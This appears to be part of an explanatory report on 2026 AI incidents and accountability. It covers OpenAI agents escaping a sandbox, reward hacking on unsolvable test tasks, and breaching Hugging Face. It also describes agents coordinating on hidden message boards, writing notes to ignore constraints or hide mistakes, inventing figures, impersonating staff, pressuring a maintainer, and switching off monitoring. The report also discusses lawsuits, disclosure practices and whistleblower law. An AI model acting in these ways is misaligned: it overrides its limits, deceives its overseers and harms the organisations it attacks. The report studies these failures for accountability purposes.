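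By November 2026, there were 41 suits over the shooting, including ones from the province and the school district. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. OpenAI argued that the US Constitution's free speech clause protects chatbot conversations, that it has no psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar argument about products in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A court could accept these arguments even if every safeguard failed.

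### What caused the deaths, and what OpenAI knew

In the Raine case, OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Claims Journal (2025). They also say that his parents quoted his chats selectively. The referrals do not rule out harm, because OpenAI itself said in August that ChatGPT could offer a crisis line early on and a harmful answer later. His earlier distress does not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT either, since the safeguards exist for people who are already at risk.

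The Tumbler Ridge killings also had several possible causes. An American, James Bryant, has pleaded not guilty to conspiring with Van Rootselaar. According to CityNews' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge co-conspirator applies for release from jail* (2026), Bryant's lawyers say that Van Rootselaar had told other people about her plans, that family and friends bought her ammunition, and that the police had returned her guns. The lawyers have an interest in spreading the blame. Even so, the victims' families would have to show that a call from OpenAI would have led the police to act differently towards someone they already knew.

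OpenAI's knowledge is clearer in the Tumbler Ridge case than in the Raine case. OpenAI had read Van Rootselaar's violent conversations by June 2025, and the dispute is about how it judged them. In the Raine case, the question is whether OpenAI knew before April 2025 that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. Its public statements don't give the date it learned this, but internal test results might. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", but he or she said so after Raine had used it, so the remark can't show what the company knew at the time.

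OpenAI has resisted releasing some of the relevant records. It is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also asked a California court to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, partly to protect a Canadian police investigation. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request, noting that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She ordered the parties to file largely unredacted complaints by December 8 and to propose redactions to the full logs afterwards.

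Those logs could provide some of the dated evidence that most cases lack. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's use fell to about three messages a day from November 2025. That would mean roughly 300 messages from then until the shooting, all after the October update. If the logs also record which model wrote each reply, outsiders could compare ChatGPT's replies to those messages with its replies from before the update.

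## How did AI companies explain their agents' break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Over the next few months, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also entered or written to other organisations' systems without permission, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own.

Most of these agents were in training or testing and unavailable to customers. The incidents still matter to outsiders because the agents reached organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test. The developers controlled most of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what an intruder had done on its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' instructions, the reasoning they wrote as they worked and the warnings its staff had received.

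### From the first warning to the first explanation

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give these dates:

- **May 12:** An agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which grew into an unauthorised message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and saw agents using the internet when they should have had no access.
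- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **July 4 to 7:** The agents' heavy activity crashed the service. OpenAI found that they had taken control of it, rebuilt it and resumed the tests.
- **July 8:** The agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- **July 11 to 13:** They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.
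- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The repair after the July 4 crash failed within about a day of the tests resuming. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, although one team had seen it in May and the staff who answered the June alert had also identified it.

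Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*) and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were involved only after they had attacked its internal systems and set off an alert. Among the agents' files, staff found credentials that Hugging Face already knew an attacker had stolen.

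OpenAI's first statement attributed the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details for others to study. OpenAI promised a technical report and delivered it 36 days after the first statement.

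### What OpenAI blamed

The immediate cause was that agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software to get out of their sandbox, the isolated environment where OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI also explained why the agents were trying to get out and why nobody stopped them, when it could have just blamed the supplier.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

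This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards during training for similar cheating, and that the cheating became more common as one training run went on. It also found that agents trained to work in teams had begun to collaborate when they were supposed to work alone. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answer to their task. They kept going because they believed the test also checked how they had found the answer, although OpenAI's version did not.

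OpenAI then listed the missing safeguards. Its commercial products include instructions and automatic reviews that discourage dangerous actions, but it had left these out so that it could measure what the models could do. It also had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, which it calls chain-of-thought monitoring, but it did not run them on these tests. It lacked clear rules on who should hear about a warning and who could stop a test.

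This account is more specific than most of the explanations that xAI gave for Grok, and OpenAI supported parts of it with experiments. In one experiment, agents given the instructions and software from its commercial products were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That is strong evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. But OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and did not say how often agents attacked without those safeguards. A hundredfold reduction also might not have prevented the attack. California estimates that about 700 agents took part, and a hundredth of that is still seven agents, each able to pass its discoveries to the rest.

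OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But it had already improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so the result may be weak evidence of how well they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on June 27 nobody did. Under a new rule that better addresses this inaction, staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

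The weakest part of the account is its description of the attack as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own evidence shows that the behaviors involved were not. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and cheating had increased during training. On May 26, other OpenAI agents had used strangers' accounts to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI considers that episode unrelated to the July attack.

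### Too narrow, or unusually open?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer and one of the harshest critics, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning and none of the employees'. The complaint about the models is only partly fair, because OpenAI's summary quotes the agents at length. He is right about the employees. OpenAI disclosed that staff let the test continue on June 27, but not who decided this, what they knew or why it seemed reasonable. It said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

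Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI treats the problem as mostly "prosaic", or fixable by ordinary engineering. In an earlier article, he had praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model while the company built new safeguards, and for saying so publicly. But he argued that such safeguards leave a deeper fault in place if models will get around restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task. OpenAI does plan to change its training, for example by rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Whether this works will depend on how often agents try to break out, which outsiders can't observe. Better isolation could reduce successful break-ins without reducing attempts.

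*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay by another critic, describes a longer pattern of at least three separate failures in how OpenAI trains its models, starting with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Its author admits it was "banged out furiously" in an afternoon. The GPT-4o and agent cases are somewhat alike, since in both, training rewarded something other than what OpenAI wanted, but that description is too broad to count as a shared root cause. A more specific similarity is how OpenAI handled warnings. Managers launched GPT-4o after testers said it felt slightly off, and staff let the agents' test continue after a security tool flagged them in June.

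OpenAI's defenders have mostly addressed its motives. Delangue said Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Both men are credible because their company was the victim. But nobody had seriously accused OpenAI of attacking Hugging Face on purpose. The charge was that OpenAI was careless, and good intentions don't rule that out.

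Dubach defends OpenAI's revisions to its account over the summer, arguing that dated corrections let readers see what a company knew at each point. In one of those revisions, OpenAI said that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. The technical report later disclosed that another model from the Astra family had taken part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI describes the two models as distinct, but someone who read only the first would probably have assumed that no model in the family was involved.

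### The German wiki and the disclosure framework

On September 4, nine days after OpenAI published its technical report, outside researchers revealed another incident in which OpenAI's agents had used somebody else's system as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a team led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

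OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission said on September 7 that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it, according to Fortune (2026). The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but it is unclear whether a dormant wiki full of agents' messages counts as either.

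The incident did little damage to the wiki, but it hurt OpenAI's credibility. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's leaders probably knew about the incident when the company called the Hugging Face attack an outlier in a published report.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, such as those where it may have to notify other organisations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that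 the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. The new deadlines would therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted most of the criticism.

OpenAI published six more incidents the same day, which Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes:

- An unreleased version of Astra wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints, which happened 27 times.
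- GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes.
- A model used someone's exposed credentials without permission to look for a county's earnings figures, failed to find them and invented some.
- A model that needed a web page to cite uploaded a file to the internet and cited that.
- Agents used an internal service as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through public websites.

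OpenAI warned that these cases do not show how often this behaviour occurs. The framework is also voluntary, so the company can still choose not to disclose an incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that a law requiring disclosure would be a more durable solution.

### How long did disclosure take?

| OpenAI incident | When it happened | Who found it first | When OpenAI found it | When it became public |
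|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI | August | By early October |
| Posts on the German wiki | August or earlier | Apparently OpenAI | Weeks before September 4 | September 4 (researchers), September 5 (OpenAI) |
| Files uploaded to create a citation | From October 2025 | OpenAI | May 25 | September 16 |
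| Exposed credentials and invented figures | May 25 or earlier | OpenAI | May 25 | September 16 |
| Escape during a training run | September 20 | OpenAI | By September 25 | By September 25 |

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for the citation and credentials cases. OpenAI published each case 114 days after finding it. Under the new framework, even a case that needs a minor investigation should take less than three weeks to publish.

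OpenAI's quickest disclosure was about the Hugging Face attack. It told Hugging Face on the day it found its connection to the attack, and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. The incidents that no outsider had noticed took much longer to become public. The September 20 escape, which OpenAI disclosed within five days, is an encouraging exception.

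OpenAI was slow both to discover the Medicare break-in and to report it. An agent accessed the portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian authorities on September 10, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. The late discovery reflects poor monitoring. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse, because OpenAI by then knew about the access and the people responsible for the portal needed to know too. Investigating takes time, but a first notice can be short and tentative, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face one within a day.

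By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The notices came from a review of roughly 50 petabytes of records, which OpenAI expected to take months. California alleges that some cases involved access to employees' personal data and that most had never become public, according to Inc. Russia. The state counts at least 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, of which the company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

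OpenAI explained these wider cases in much less detail than the Hugging Face case. It said that models sometimes used internet access in unintended ways or "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). In the first problem, an agent misuses access that it was supposed to have, and in the second, OpenAI gave it too much. An organisation that received a notice would want to know which problem applied to it. OpenAI added that Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found, which may be true, but it had not finished its review.

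### "Misconfigured evaluations" at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. These details come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest break-in, a much longer delay than for the Hugging Face attack but similar to the delay for some of OpenAI's less publicised incidents.

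A misconfigured evaluation is an immediate cause, as the unauthorised prompt edit was at xAI. It explains how agents could reach real organisations, but not why someone could start a hacking test with the wrong settings or why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. A root-cause explanation would cover who checks the settings before a test, whether anything blocks the agents if the settings are wrong, and who monitors the test.

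Where the fault lies also depends on what the agents believed. If Anthropic's models thought the real organisations were practice targets, they were doing roughly what the test asked, and most of the fault lies in the set-up. But some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and went ahead anyway. Better settings would fix a faulty set-up, but they would only hide an agent's willingness to do things it thinks are probably outside its task. The agents' written reasoning would help investigators work out which problem they are dealing with, so a developer that blames the configuration should publish some of it.

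Developers often let outside firms and government institutes run such tests. According to Dubach, for example, OpenAI said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. A contractor's mistake is again only an immediate cause, because the developer chose the contractor, supplied the model and decided which safeguards to remove. The developer could also have checked the set-up or required the contractor to report problems promptly. It still has to explain its own part, even if the contractor shares the blame.

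Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. These similar delays support OpenAI's claim that the problem extends across the industry, but they also suggest that the companies were not monitoring their agents very closely during tests.

### Have the promised changes worked?

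Most of the incidents that came to light after August don't show whether OpenAI's new safeguards work, because they happened before the company could have put them in place. The agent accessed the Medicare portal in June, and the six incidents that came to light on September 16 had all occurred by early August. But they are further evidence of the weaknesses that OpenAI admitted, and they count against its claim that the attack was an outlier.

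The September 20 escape, which came 25 days after OpenAI had promised stronger isolation, is a better test. An agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

At least one safeguard therefore failed or was missing. In its plan, OpenAI listed its improvements under the heading "Changes made", but described many of them as still under way, and said in the summary that some research needed further upgrades before it could resume. The agent may have escaped because OpenAI restarted training too soon, before finishing this work, or because the finished design was too weak to do what OpenAI had said it would. To settle this, OpenAI would have to say which of the promised controls covered that run.

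Monitoring may have worked better. OpenAI stopped the affected run and disclosed the escape within days, whereas in May and June it had let the agents use their message boards for weeks. If the new monitors raised the alarm, they worked as a backup when another safeguard failed, as layered safeguards are meant to. But in October OpenAI admitted that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn monitoring off, so this layer could fail too.

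OpenAI also paused training twice. In August, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept a larger run on hold. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and move staff to safety work. According to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the larger run on August 28, about three weeks before the next escape.

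OpenAI's second pause, announced on September 25, covered the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, not to the September 20 escape. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to Infobae, California alleges that the pause lasted five days and that work had restarted by October 1.

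A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. But it prevents incidents only while it lasts. After that, its value depends on what the company changed before restarting, and the second escape suggests that OpenAI had not changed enough during the first pause. Five days could be enough to close one gap in a network, but it is a short time to correct the habits that OpenAI traced to months of training in its own report, or to check that a correction had worked. OpenAI could make its pauses more convincing by publishing its restart conditions in advance and, afterwards, the test results that met them.

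## What can journalists, users, researchers and employees find out?

OpenAI has not said who let its agents' test continue after the June alert, and nobody outside the company can look it up. Outsiders have still uncovered a lot that developers had not announced. Users see what a chatbot wrote. Journalists can try the product and persuade people to talk, and researchers can measure how often something goes wrong. Employees may know what managers heard and decided.

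### What users can save

A user usually has only the prompt and the answer, which are enough to show that a failure happened if the record is good. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser and take a screenshot of the result, and even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message that asked for the shocking answer. A better record includes the whole conversation, the date and time, the model's name and any custom instructions. A share link also helps, because the developer's servers host the conversation and other people can compare it with the screenshot.

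Even a perfect record of one conversation can't show how common a failure is. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and fails once in a million, its users could post a thousand authentic and alarming screenshots every day.

Users on their own can make a developer disclose very little. European data protection law entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which should include their chats. Elsewhere they mostly have to sue, as the families in the ChatGPT cases did.

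An organisation that agents have attacked can find out more because it has its own server records, as Hugging Face did in July. On the German wiki, a moderator found the agents' messages in June and started deleting them, and the agents created backup pages. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees began visiting the wiki after the activity had stopped. Those visits are evidence of what OpenAI knew that doesn't rely on the company's own account.

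### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs: two accounts of one attack

In October 2026, AI agents repeatedly probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The agents were part of a test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company. Both organisations published accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

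The fullest summary of both sides is in TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news article. Trajectory Labs wanted to know whether agents would break rules when their task was impossible. It told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and kept telling them never to stop or give up. Then:

- **October 20:** About 40 agents searched Epoch's site for administrators' passwords and private test logs. Epoch noticed and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up.
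- **October 21:** Trajectory Labs, which had found the activity while reading the agents' transcripts, told Epoch. They agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the site.
- **October 23:** Some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it. When Trajectory Labs blocked direct connections, one agent reached the site's public pages through another company's web-reading service.
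- **From October 26:** Epoch agreed to further tests with internet access, and the agents sent the decoy more than 65,000 requests.

Epoch could count the requests and check what the agents had reached, but it could not tell from its server logs what instructions the agents had or which model they ran on. Epoch says it has not independently verified that the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so that detail depends on Trajectory Labs' account.

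Trajectory Labs had the instructions and the transcripts. Without them, a reader of Epoch's account might think that Gemini attacks websites during ordinary work. Readers would also have to trust Trajectory Labs that its own agents had stolen nothing if Epoch had not published its account. Comparing the two accounts also shows that Epoch noticed the first attack while it was happening, whereas Trajectory Labs learned of it by reading transcripts, so the tester apparently was not watching closely.

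According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, but concedes that it had too few safeguards and should have asked Epoch's permission first. The events of October 23 are more damaging, because Trajectory Labs had already been warned and had chosen a fix, which failed within three days. Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on November 2. Trajectory Labs and Epoch had been cooperating since October 21, so their accounts are not fully independent, and neither can speak for Google.

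A tester's account can also change how many failures outsiders should count. The security firm Irregular ran the evaluation behind break-ins that several developers reported. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that a customer first disclosed the problem on July 30, the day Anthropic published its incidents, and that all the later disclosures concern the same faulty test scenario. Irregular has an interest in saying this. If it is right, the companies' announcements are one piece of evidence about how that test was set up, although each model's behaviour in the test is still evidence about that model. Irregular also waited for its customers to comment before publishing, so outsiders shouldn't expect a contractor to be the first to warn them.

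### What journalists can force

Journalists can't compel anyone to answer, but a company that knows a story is coming often prefers to give its own version. In May, Google's Gemini guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a test by Irregular. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). OpenAI likewise confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it.

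Google called its case "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three instances. Google had not disclosed the case because it did not consider it misalignment. Google may be right about that, and transcripts would show whether it is. But that is a poor reason not to disclose the case, because the model had still entered three companies' websites with guessed passwords.

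Reporters can also retest a fix, as Reuters did with Grok's image tools, and they can obtain documents and interview staff. A company may not answer their questions if it has nothing to gain from replying. MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) reports that the technology site Ars Technica asked the major chatbot makers about users' delusions, and only Anthropic answered before publication.

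Critics of the coverage have a point. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures the real issues. Reporters also favor surprising failures. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), for example, includes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and went no further. The incident is memorable, but it doesn't show how often the model does such things.

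Google and OpenAI kept quiet about some of the incidents until reporters found them, so those are unlikely to have been publicity stunts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models, which might explain an incident that a company announced with fanfare.

### What researchers can trace and measure

Agents that use the public internet leave traces there. After Reuters reported on the German wiki, volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one volunteer, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected exposed access keys and used them to pull data from an FBI crime statistics site.

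A team led by the research lab Transluce used the public records of a web security service to find that AI agents had been using the service to get around internet restrictions since at least March 6, at least two months before the previously known incidents (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The team linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI.

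A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. The researchers found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information, and they could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. Public traces are usually not enough to establish who was responsible. For example, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page summarises one volunteer's discovery as "Model and operator unknown".

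Researchers can't calculate how often AI agents fail without knowing how many times nothing went wrong, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the non-profit evaluator METR, doesn't include that information. Of the 24 incidents METR drew from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers mostly reflect what the two companies chose to publish, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that nobody reported or caught.

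Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could give a rate because it had run the tests itself. Agents went beyond the limits of its hacking tests in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of those 10 runs apparently involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122. AISI found 19 separate actions, but most of them came from one agent's sustained activity over four days. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

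Anthropic then reviewed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model from the attack, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic had reason to investigate because of AISI's discovery, and its access let it go further than AISI had.

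### How to retest a fix

Suppose a chatbot used to give a harmful answer in 10% of attempts, and its developer says the problem is fixed. A reporter tries the old prompt five times and gets five safe answers. That would happen 59% of the time even if nothing had changed (0.9^5). With 30 attempts, the chance of getting only safe answers would fall to 4%.

As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. A rate above 10% is therefore unlikely after 30 such attempts, and a rate above 1% is unlikely after 300. A partial fix is harder to confirm. A tester would need about 435 attempts on each version to reliably detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

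The tester should use the same prompts before and after the fix, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. Otherwise the model may seem better only because the second set of prompts was easier. A developer can train its model to handle prompts it has seen, so the tester can publish some and hold back the rest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that went further. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts inside a secure computing enclave, and graded the answers. This arrangement kept both Google's model and AVERI's questions confidential.

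The model version matters as much as the prompts, so a tester should record the exact model name, the date, and whether the test used the public app or a direct connection to the model. Developers also retire models, which can make results hard to repeat. In one test described by MINT Research, three models elaborated on users' delusions as conversations grew longer, and all three have since been retired.

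Even a government tester may not get the right version of a model in time to test it. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a method that defeats the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

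Finally, the tester needs a comparison. Running the old version alongside the new one measures how well the fix worked. Running a rival's model shows whether the failure was avoidable or the task was just hard. Reuters' result was especially informative for this reason, because Grok's competitors refused. Whoever grades the answers should not know which model wrote them.

### Permission to test

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards and large-scale automated querying. Researchers who do either may lose their accounts or receive a lawyer's letter. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes three changes. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who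 test in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer that might be affected, because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of this. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, but it selected the participants and bound them to confidentiality. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further, promising not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow conditions such as respecting users' data. This protects evaluators to whom the company has given access, but a student who finds a flaw using an ordinary account has much less assurance against retaliation.

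### What employees know, and whom they may tell

Employees, unlike journalists, users and outside researchers, can supply evidence of what a company knew and when. After the wiki story broke, unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks about the agents there, according to Fortune. That claim is specific enough that OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

The best-known insider warnings have instead been about companies' priorities and the danger of AI as a whole. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Neither company responded to NPR for its 2026 article *Why are the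 people building the most powerful AI so worried*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

These statements are good evidence of what some well-informed people fear. They don't show that a particular safeguard failed or that a manager ignored a particular warning, so they are little help in judging a company's explanation of an incident.

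Confidentiality agreements discourage the more useful kind of disclosure. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from the promises. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.

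California's SB 53 grants a narrower right. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models may not silence or punish these employees when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

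The EU AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects current employees and others, including contractors and former staff. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason, and a confidentiality agreement can't waive the protection. The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act in time, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would be futile or risky. It is less clear how far the directive would help someone employed in San Francisco.

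SB 53 would have given little protection to an OpenAI employee who wanted to reveal the wiki incident in August. It would have been hard to argue that agents' messages on a dormant website endangered 50 lives, and the law would not have protected a call to Reuters in any case. The employee could have gone to the attorney general with evidence that OpenAI had broken its reporting duties or misled the public about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids.

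## When should a regulator stop accepting explanations?

After a first failure, most regulators ask the company what happened and accept a reasonable promise to fix it. The best-known theory of when they should stop is responsive regulation, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name.

Regulators and scholars had long argued over whether companies obey the law only when threatened or respond better to persuasion. According to *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007), Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides were partly right. They said a regulator should start with persuasion, become tougher if the company doesn't respond, and ease off once it does.

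### The enforcement pyramid

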